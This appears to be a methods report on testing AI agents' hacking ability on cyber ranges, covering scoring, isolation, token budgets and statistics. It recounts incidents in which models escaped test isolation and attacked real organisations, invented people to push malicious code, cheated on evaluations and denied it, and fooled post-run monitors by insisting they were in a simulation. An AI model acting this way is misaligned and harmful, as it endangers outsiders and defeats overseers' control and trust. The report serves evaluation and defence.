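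| Network | Defender | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|
| EquifaxSmall (6 hosts) | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| | On one machine | 4 of 6 flags |
| | On every machine, or central | 0 flags |
| EnterpriseA (30 hosts) | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | On one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| | On every machine, or central | 0 flags |
| Scenario A | None | 11 hosts in 4 hours 11 minutes |
| | Opus 4.6 | 6 hosts in 12 hours 9 minutes |
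| | alias2-mini | 11 hosts in 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Scenario B | None | 16 hosts in about 48 hours, over five sessions |
| | Opus 4.6 | 0 hosts in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| | alias2-mini | 0 hosts in 4 hours 39 minutes |

The paper summarises these results as a fall in attack success to between 0% and 55%. But that range excludes the defenders on single machines, which let the attacker take 60% to 70% of the flags, and alias2-mini's defence of Scenario A, which did not change the number of hosts lost. The 55% represents the six hosts the attacker took in Scenario A, compared with 11 when nobody was defending. The attacker still gained control of the whole domain.

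The paper also credits defenders with protecting flags that the attacker would have missed anyway. One defender in EnterpriseA guarded a database that the attacker never reached. The attacker took 20 flags, the same as with no defence, yet the paper gives the defender a 33% success rate because 10 of the 30 flags remained. An evaluator should compare a defended run with an undefended one, not with a perfect attack.

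The complete successes on MHBench have a different problem, because the researchers measured only flags and not whether the network remained usable. In EnterpriseA, the defenders stopped the attack by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable. A real company would have lost its website and databases, but the range had no users, and this counted as a perfect defence. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of contests in which AI agents both attack and defend, requires services to stay available and notes that such tests are scarce. Teams in Locked Shields are also expected to keep the power on. Simulated users are useful here even if their traffic isn't very realistic, because a program can count how many of them can still do their work.

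Scenario B contains the best example of a defender detecting and stopping an attack. The Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the block and failed. In Scenario A, the same model took about two hours to notice the attack and never contained it. It had changed the staff passwords but left default passwords on the monitoring system, and the attacker found one of the new passwords in that system's records.

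Alias2-mini spotted suspicious connections in Scenario A after about 20 minutes, much sooner than Opus 4.6, but it then protected the wrong things and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. In Scenario B it never detected the attack, and it put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls. The attacker still failed, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and software that limited repeated login attempts, so the zero in the table is almost no evidence of alias2-mini's skill. The time allowed also differed. Without a defender, the attacker took only three hosts in its first session of about four hours and needed several more sessions to take the rest.

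The researchers ran each defended scenario on CYBER RANGES only once per defender, so luck may explain some of the differences. They told the attacker to be stealthy, but it made thousands of login attempts. They acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better than they would against a careful attacker. Some of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES and others for Alias Robotics, and both companies have a commercial interest in the results.

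Adding a second agent also gives the first one something new to attack. In an early run, the attacker and defender shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which included administrator passwords. An attack that succeeds using those passwords shows only that the test was badly set up. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that defended networks will stay difficult because better models will improve both attack and defense. That's plausible, but one may improve more than the other. Opus 4.6 attacked far better than alias2-mini, which captured no flags on MHBench, yet the two models defended MHBench's networks about equally well.

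### Scoring detection

An attacker facing a security team has to "avoid or outpace" it, as AISI put it (quoted by Mathur). A score that counts only completed steps doesn't measure whether the attacker did either, so evaluators can record four more things.

*Alerts raised* is the simplest measure, but a raw count can mislead. In Scenario A, the defender detected 6,192 login attempts by the attacker, and a security team would treat them as one incident. It's better to group related alerts and record how serious each group is.

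*Time to first alert* should mean the time until the first alert that someone would act on. If the simulated background produces false alarms, the evaluator can have an analyst read the alerts in order without knowing which ones the agent caused. The time when the analyst picks out an alert the agent caused is more informative than the time when the software produced it.

*Progress before a response* combines speed and stealth. Let t be the time of the first alert that someone acts on, r the time the defenders take to respond, and P(x) the share of the attack that the agent has completed by time x. If the response ends the attack, the agent's score is P(t + r). An agent that would reach its objective at time T succeeds only if T is earlier than t + r, so the defenders must respond within about T − t to stop it.

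*A penalty for noisy actions* gives agents a reason to be careful. The evaluator might subtract 0.1 from the score for each serious incident, so an agent that completes the whole attack but causes four incidents scores 0.6 instead of 1. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, so the evaluator should also publish the score without it. The agent needs to know about the penalty before the test starts, because otherwise the test measures how noisy the agent is when it has no reason to be quiet.

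### An invented run with a 30-minute response

Suppose that an agent has to complete five steps in an office network where tools record its actions but nobody responds.

| Time | Event | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent starts on an office workstation | 0 |
| 0:35 | It gains control of a second workstation | 1 |
| 1:10 | Failed logins on a file server raise the first serious alert | 1 |
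| 1:25 | It gets into the file server | 2 |
| 1:50 | It finds an administrator's password | 3 |
| 2:05 | It logs in to the domain controller, which raises a second alert | 4 |
| 2:30 | It copies the target file | 5 |

Without a defender, this run is a complete success. If a defender acts on the first alert and locks the agent out within 30 minutes, the attack ends at 1:40 at the latest. By then the agent has completed two of the five steps and hasn't found the password, so the run fails.

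A defender would have had up to 80 minutes to stop this attack, from the first alert until the agent copied the file. A team that missed the first alert among dozens of false alarms and responded 30 minutes after the second would have locked the agent out at 2:35, five minutes after it had copied the file.

An evaluator can do this calculation from the logs of undefended runs, without paying for a security team. With twelve runs, the evaluator could report how many would still have succeeded if defenders had responded after 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours. A company that knows its team's usual response time can then look up the relevant figure.

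The calculation assumes that the defender shuts the agent out of every machine at once. By 1:40, the agent controls two workstations and a file server. A defender who disconnected only the file server would leave it with the workstations, from which it might find another way to the password. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not someone is responding. An agent that knew about a defender might move more slowly and trigger its first alert later, or not at all. Evaluators can check both assumptions by repeating a few of the runs against a live defender.

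## Isolating the test from real systems

Real attackers use the internet to read about new vulnerabilities, download tools and rent servers to attack from. An agent without internet access can do none of this, so it may perform worse than it would in a real attack. But a connected agent can harm people outside the test. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all attacked outsiders during tests.

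Internet access can also raise a model's score by letting it look up solutions instead of working them out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past tests and found models that had looked up walkthroughs and answers to hacking puzzles online.

### Four ways to handle the internet

Isolation measures keep an agent's actions inside the range. Evaluators can close the range completely or allow some contact with the outside.

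| Arrangement | Risk to outsiders | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | Low, if someone has confirmed that it is closed | Online research, new tools, and attacks that use outside services |
| Approved list of services | Higher, because each permitted service becomes part of the barrier | Everything not on the list |
| Simulated internet | Low, if the simulation itself is closed | Whatever the builders didn't copy, and possibly the agent's belief that it is real |
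| Open access under supervision | Highest, because safety depends on how fast someone can stop a run | Little realism, but answers may be online |

Even a closed range usually has one outside connection, because the largest commercial models run on their developers' servers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to allow only this connection by default and to keep its access keys outside the range. Testers can restore some realism by copying tools, software packages and manuals into the range beforehand. The copies go out of date, but they keep conditions the same between runs.

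An approved list suits tests that need a few outside services, such as a cloud login provider. Each of those services needs as much protection as the rest of the barrier. OpenAI's isolation failed in July 2026 even though its list had only one service.

Builders simulate the internet by creating fake websites, code repositories and perhaps people for the agent to interact with. If the agent attacks a software project outside its task or deceives its maintainer, nobody is harmed, and evaluators can count how often this happens.

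A cheaper method is to have a second language model simulate the outside world by making up a response to each of the agent's commands, as Anthropic did in some experiments. This can show what an agent would try, but not whether its attack would work, because there is no real software to attack.

### Access left open by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) concerns capture-the-flag hacking puzzles in test environments run by Irregular. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, they had access, which neither company knew because of a misunderstanding between them. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

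One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and Anthropic later concluded that all of them probably belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. The model used credentials from one firm to get into that firm's live database. After its assigned target went offline, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into another company's application.

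The two companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the incidents. Anthropic itself found them only after OpenAI disclosed a breach on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including a fourth incident in January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including some from training, and found no other cases as serious.

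The four incidents took place in seven runs, a tiny share of the roughly 141,000 that Anthropic first searched. That share doesn't show how often a model misuses an open connection, because the total counts runs in which the models could have got online, whether or not they did.

Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside testers until the testers agreed to stricter practices. It also added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and moved its riskiest internal tests to more strongly isolated environments.

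Meta had a similar failure. It confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. SiliconANGLE reports that the companies had meant to keep the model off the web, that the victim was an unnamed outside organisation, and that it is unclear whether the model reached internal data. ComplexDiscovery links Irregular's environments to incidents at three AI companies. When developers share a testing company, the same kind of mistake can expose outsiders to several developers' models. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces new measures and a white paper on running cyber tests securely.

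### A barrier that failed

OpenAI (2026) describes a test environment that was meant to be isolated except for one connection, to an internal service for installing software packages. Agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. In July, agents got past these restrictions while attempting ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks. They reached the internet, inferred that the AI company Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems.

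OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also used accounts on four other services and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but didn't affect OpenAI's customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models.

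OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents reach the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already used monitors to read models' reasoning during much of its training, but it didn't use them during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

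The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the review to 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the report found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 took part in the attack.

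The message board also undermines the test's scores. If agents can share what they find, twelve successes are weaker evidence that a model is reliable than twelve separate ones would be, because eleven of the agents may have copied the twelfth. The records of the runs are also suspect, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

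### Access that AISI allowed on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AISI ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in total. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Only AISI's other systems were off limits, and the agents didn't try to break into them.

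In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

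Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The 21% figure is hard to interpret because one agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so some of the nine runs may have gone out of bounds only because an earlier one had.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI stopped every run within an hour. It worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users it had contacted.

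In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem unsolvable within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed, so the mistake can't be the full explanation. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding live monitoring, finer control over network traffic, and checks that the intended solution works.

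### When an agent treats real systems as part of the exercise

An agent's task in a hacking test is to attack, so if it believes everything it encounters is simulated, it has little reason to hold back. Anthropic explained its incidents this way in July, but later withdrew the explanation because it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To check whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received from other systems, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

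Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points after editing what the model had just seen. At one of these points, adding signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued the attack in about 45% of replays either way. A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package as planned, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

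Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the task. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Telling the model only that the company was real might not have stopped it.

The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the probability that it had stopped after n such stretches would be

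1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ,

which reaches about 50% after 12 stretches, or 120 actions. Anthropic points out that the decisions may not be independent, in which case a model that doesn't stop early might never stop.

These experiments are limited because the edited records may not have looked natural to the models, other AI models classified most of the results, and Anthropic was investigating its own products. AISI is more cautious about its own incident and says the evidence on what the agents believed is mixed.

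### When an agent suspects a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would on a real network. It might attack more freely because it expects no victims, or make no effort to hide. It could also hold back to look safe.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic doesn't claim to know whether they would stop on a real network or wrongly decide that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

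OpenAI's agents knew they were being tested, and this changed their behaviour. Most already had the correct flag through cheating but thought the scorer would also check how they had found it. The scorer did not check this, but in many cases the belief led them to keep attacking Hugging Face for days. A real intruder has no scorer to satisfy, so this part of their behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent would attack a company.

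The rest of the setup can matter at least as much. When OpenAI ran a model with ChatGPT's instructions and software, its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

Evaluators can measure how much an agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects its score on a closed range. They could tell the agent in some runs that it is in an exercise, tell it in others that it is on a client's live network with the client's permission, and tell it nothing in the rest. If the success rates hardly differ, the agent's suspicions probably don't affect the score much, unless it disbelieved what it was told.

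### Checks before, during and after a run

Before a run, someone other than the builder should try to reach the outside from the agent's starting position and from every other machine in the range. Reading the configuration is not enough, because reviews can miss errors, as they did with Zero Energy's router. A staging copy of a production system also needs this check, because it may still be linked to live services. Anthropic asks testers to verify isolation before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and report if it succeeds.

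The agent also needs a written scope that lists the permitted targets, actions and networks. Anthropic recommends instructing the agent, for example, "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access, which may be false. One mention at the start may not be enough for a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before an action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Builders should also check that no fictional company shares its name with a real one.

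Anthropic wants testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look outside the test network. Testers can't confirm this for networks with no planted attack path, so those networks need stricter isolation and a permitted way for the agent to give up. When Anthropic told its research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four steps of finding that its target was offline. But an agent with this option may also give up on a network it could have solved, so evaluators should count the runs where it gives up separately.

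During the run, a monitor needs to compare the agent's actions and network traffic with the written scope. Reading the agent's reasoning helps but can mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

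Someone must also have the authority to stop a run at any hour. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, has warned that detection after the fact will not be enough. If a monitor ends a run by mistake, evaluators shouldn't count that run as a failed attack.

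After a test, evaluators need to search the records of every run, including the unsuccessful ones, and compare them with network logs that the agents couldn't alter. They should notify anyone affected as soon as they can. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the companies it could reach on 27 July. For those three days, the companies didn't know that someone had their credentials or data. Preparing a list of emergency contacts and a draft notice before the test would shorten such delays.

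An outside investigation should cover the whole period in which something could have gone wrong. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows this by giving METR access to records outside the dates of the known incidents.

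## Running and scoring the test

Once a network is built and isolated, the evaluator must decide how to run the agent on it and what to count as a success. AISI's The Last Ones shows how much these decisions matter, because many models have attempted it. The network has about 20 hosts in four segments and a planted attack path of 32 steps. Agents start from assumed compromise and may use up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per run.

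| Model | Reported | Complete solutions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the July result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two Mythos rows have the same model name, so evaluators should record the exact version they tested.

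### Tools, instructions and safeguards

A language model only produces text, so it needs software, called a scaffold, to pass its commands to the range and return the output. The scaffold also has to handle the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. For long runs, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a "compaction" tool that lets an agent keep track of more of its history within that limit. Without one, an agent might lose access to a password it found 20 steps earlier.

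Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, which presents a scaffold called ARTEMIS, argues that better scaffolds can solve many of the problems agents have with complex tasks. ARTEMIS's developers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but AISI also says that its own simple scaffold lowers success rates on its shorter tasks. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. Running every model with the same simple scaffold is enough to compare them, but claiming that a model can't do a task requires testing it with the best scaffold available.

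Instructions that name the vulnerable server can make a task easier even if they contain no technical hints, because the agent doesn't have to find the target. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes nine web puzzles that agents attempted either one at a time or by searching the whole domain that hosted them. In the wider search, the agents jumped between sites and missed some of the flags, and each flag they found cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

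Safeguards matter because a model that refuses to attack scores zero, just like one that doesn't know how. AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models they compared with Kimi K3. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but these didn't stop it from attacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused shorter tasks, and that a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals. An evaluator who wants to know what the released product would do should leave the safeguards on and count refusals as failures, but one who wants to measure the model's underlying ability should treat refusals as missing data.

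### The effect of the token budget

No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. With a budget of 10 million, every model in the table would have had zero complete solutions, and an evaluator could have concluded that none of them was capable of the attack. Even at 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was still making progress when its runs ended, so its score of 3 of 10 is a lower bound on what it could do with that scaffold.

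On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds four points, going from 50 million to 100 million also adds about four, but takes ten times as many extra tokens. The tasks that agents solve only with a larger budget can include the hardest ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

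A fixed token limit lowers scores most on long tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled human longer. It also holds back newer models more, since they make better use of extra tokens. One of AISI's measures of progress is the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI keeps the lower limit for some tests so that old and new results are comparable, and because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for the tests to measure their ability.

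Evaluators can show how token use affects the score by plotting one against the other. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is enough when extra spending barely changes it, but otherwise the measure must account for spending. Readers should check how many runs each part of the plot averages. In AISI's April chart, the lines for three models average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that, so a bend at 10 million could come from the change in the sample.

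Results also depend on how the tokens are divided between runs. An evaluator with 100 million tokens could do one long run or ten runs of 10 million each. Several short runs can work well on a puzzle that needs one lucky idea, but on The Last Ones they would all have failed.

Runs with the same token budget can differ widely in cost. At the prices AISI used, a 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although many weak attempts may never produce a complete attack.

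One way to choose a budget is to calculate the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Ten runs at $85 with three successes would cost $283 per success. This figure is usually high at small budgets because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack would cost. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do the task at all may need a much larger one.

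Time limits can distort results in a similar way. Half of GPT-6 Astra's completed runs on Zero Energy took at least 42.6 hours, so most of them would have failed under a 24-hour limit. The faster GPT-6.2 Astra would have kept at least half of its successes. An evaluator might then have mistaken a difference in speed for a difference in hacking ability, and some of that speed difference may depend on how busy the developer's servers were.

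### Complete solutions and completed steps

The rate of complete solutions is the easiest result to understand, but it does not distinguish a run that stops at step 31 from one that stops at step 1. It can also double when the agent becomes only slightly more reliable. Real steps are not equally difficult, but if an agent had the same chance s of completing each of the 32 steps, and one failure ended the run, its chance of a complete solution would be s³². An agent that completed each step 96.3% of the time would solve the range in 30% of runs, and one that completed each step 98.4% of the time would solve it in 60%.

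Counting steps shows partial progress, but the average hides how the runs differ. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten runs in April, and three of those runs completed all 32. The other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Mythos's advantage came largely from the three runs it completed.

The builders also decide what counts as a step. Finding a machine might count as one step and taking it over as another, even if the second is 50 times harder. An agent that finds a valid route around five planned steps could score lower than one that follows the plan and then fails. It's better to publish the number of runs that reached each major milestone, such as the first new machine or control of the domain, along with the average and the number of complete solutions.

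The report also needs to state whether a success rate is for a single run or a set of attempts. An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The 97% figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying without consequences, but the 30% figure is more relevant if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

### Cooling Tower and the misreading of failures

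Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. In April, Claude Mythos Preview stalled in the office-IT part, so its failure was not evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

The chance of completing a range like this is the product of two others:

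P(complete) = P(reach the equipment) × P(finish the attack, once there)

If no run reaches the equipment, there is no data on the second probability, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. But in the May result, at most ten runs reached the equipment and three finished, so the newer version finished at least 30% of the attacks that reached the equipment.

An evaluator can measure the second part separately by starting some runs next to the industrial equipment. Those runs need their own score because they skip the steps needed to reach it. Starting there also reduces the risk that a developer cites a model's failure in the office network as evidence that it is safe around power stations.

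AISI points out that its charts of completed steps show where a model stalled, but not whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. One way to find out is to save the state of the range just before the usual stalling point and give it to a fresh copy of the agent, with a short summary of what the first copy had learned. If the fresh copy gets through, the original probably had trouble managing the long run.

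### What ten runs can show

Agents behave differently each time, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of the underlying success rate. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method finds the range of true rates that fit the result. Its 95% intervals are:

| Result | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The last row shows the result for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Its lower limit is below the 78% that a one-sided calculation gives, because a two-sided interval allows half as much error at each end.

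The first two intervals overlap a lot, so it isn't clear that the newer Mythos version was better than the older one. Fisher's exact test compares the two versions more directly. If the version made no difference, chance would split the nine successes in 20 runs at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The newer version may well be better, as its first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest, but ten runs each on The Last Ones aren't enough to establish it.

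If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need nearly 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with this test. At $85 a run, 100 runs would cost about $8,500 in model use, which is small compared with the cost of spending five months building a range.

Step counts use more of the information in each run, but they are also uncertain. The shaded bands on AISI's charts span the range from the worst run to the best. Adding runs can widen these bands but never narrow them, whereas a confidence interval usually narrows, so evaluators can't use overlap between the bands to test whether two models differ.

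The intervals above assume that the runs are independent, which requires a full reset between them. They also assume that the evaluator didn't stop as soon as the results looked good. With a true success rate of 30%, evaluators who each stopped at their first success would report an average rate of about 52%. Fixing the number of runs beforehand avoids this bias. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

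### Twelve runs on one network

All of these intervals describe what would happen if someone repeated the test on the same network. Readers usually want to know what would happen on other networks, which the intervals don't describe, because even twelve runs on one network sample only that network.

A hypothetical agent that always succeeds on half of all company networks and always fails on the other half has an average success rate of 50% across networks. If an evaluator picks one network and does twelve runs, the agent will succeed either 12 times, with a confidence interval of 74–100%, or 0 times, with an interval of 0–26%. Neither interval contains 50%. Both are correct for the chosen network, but they don't estimate the average across networks.

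With m randomly chosen networks and n runs on each, the variance of the average success rate is

τ²/m + σ²/(mn),

where τ² measures how much the agent's success rate varies between networks and σ² how much its results vary between runs on the same network. More runs reduce only the second term. The table uses invented figures, with an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between networks, so τ² is 0.09 and σ² is 0.16.

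| Design | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 network, 12 runs | 32 points |
| 3 networks, 4 runs each | 21 points |
| 12 networks, 1 run each | 14 points |
| 1 network, 1,000 runs | 30 points |

Twelve runs on twelve networks give a much better estimate than 1,000 runs on one. An evaluator who tests a single network can't estimate τ² and so can't calculate the standard error for other networks. AISI seems to recognise this problem. In May it had only two ranges and didn't use them to estimate how long a task models can complete. It also treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its larger set of short tasks.

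Repeating runs on one network is still useful because it shows whether the agent is reliable and makes evaluators less likely to miss something the agent does only occasionally. But after the first few runs, spending the money on another network usually provides more information. The new network has to differ in ways that matter, since changing only the machine names in The Last Ones would not produce a second independent sample.

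### Reviewing the logs

A score doesn't show how an agent got its result, so evaluators need to read the log, or transcript, of the agent's messages, its commands and the responses to them. Logs can reveal successes that don't count and failures that weren't the agent's fault. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tools as well as weaknesses in the models.

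Unintended shortcuts are common enough to need a systematic search. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. Examples include searching online for the solution and probing the scoring software. Every model AISI checked attempted to cheat in some hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An automated monitor detected these attempts and may have missed others. The rates don't measure how often cheating raised a score.

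A reviewer checking for cheating has to read the log to see which commands the model ran and what they did. Asking the model is a poor substitute. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

The review is easier if the evaluator writes down the scope, the planned attack path and the known risks before the first run. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a method for searching more logs than people could read. CAISI gives several AI models the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of cheating categories, with examples of what does and doesn't belong in each. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases where the average rating is at least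 5. A separate label marks cases where the cheating led directly to the solution.

People should then check every flagged run, every complete solution and a random sample of the rest. The sample gives some idea of how much the automated reviewers miss. AISI tested its monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, and it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating remains in those results. This claim is reasonable, but it depends on reviewers recognising every shortcut.

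For each suspicious success, the reviewer needs to decide whether the agent would have succeeded without the shortcut. An agent may try to read the scoring files, fail, and then complete the attack properly. That success still counts, but the report should mention the attempt. If the agent used a real weakness in the simulated company that the builders had overlooked, the attack also succeeded, but the result doesn't show whether the agent could complete the planned path. A solution taken from the scoring software doesn't show that the agent could attack the network by any path.

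Suppose an agent solves a range in 6 of 10 runs, and the review finds that two of the solutions depended on a leak from the scoring software. The evaluator should report both the original 6 of 10 and the 4 of 10 that remain valid. Dropping the two runs would give 4 of 8, which assumes they would have gone like the others. The agent might have solved neither, one or both without the leak, so it could have had between 4 and 6 successes in the ten runs. The best remedy is to close the leak and run all ten again on the corrected range.

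Evaluators can exclude a run that stopped because a server crashed, if the person making that decision doesn't know how well the agent was doing. They should list these exclusions in the published result, along with the model version, scaffold, instructions, safeguards, token and time limits, and number of networks. If possible, they should also publish the logs, with anything dangerous removed, so others can look for shortcuts the first reviewers missed.

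## What tests on real networks have found

Very few organisations have let researchers run attack agents on systems in use and then published the results. The most thorough published test was on a university's live network. Other teams have used substitutes, which are safer and easier to test than a live network but show less about a real intrusion. AISI used a copy of its own research platform, a UK government team used public source code, and researchers at a Portuguese security company used practice applications.

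### Professionals and agents on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 hosts in 12 segments, mostly running Unix-type systems. Every tester had an account with a student's permissions, so none had to start entirely from outside. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules on patching. Many companies are probably less careful, but unlike AISI's Zero Energy, these networks weren't designed to keep out experts.

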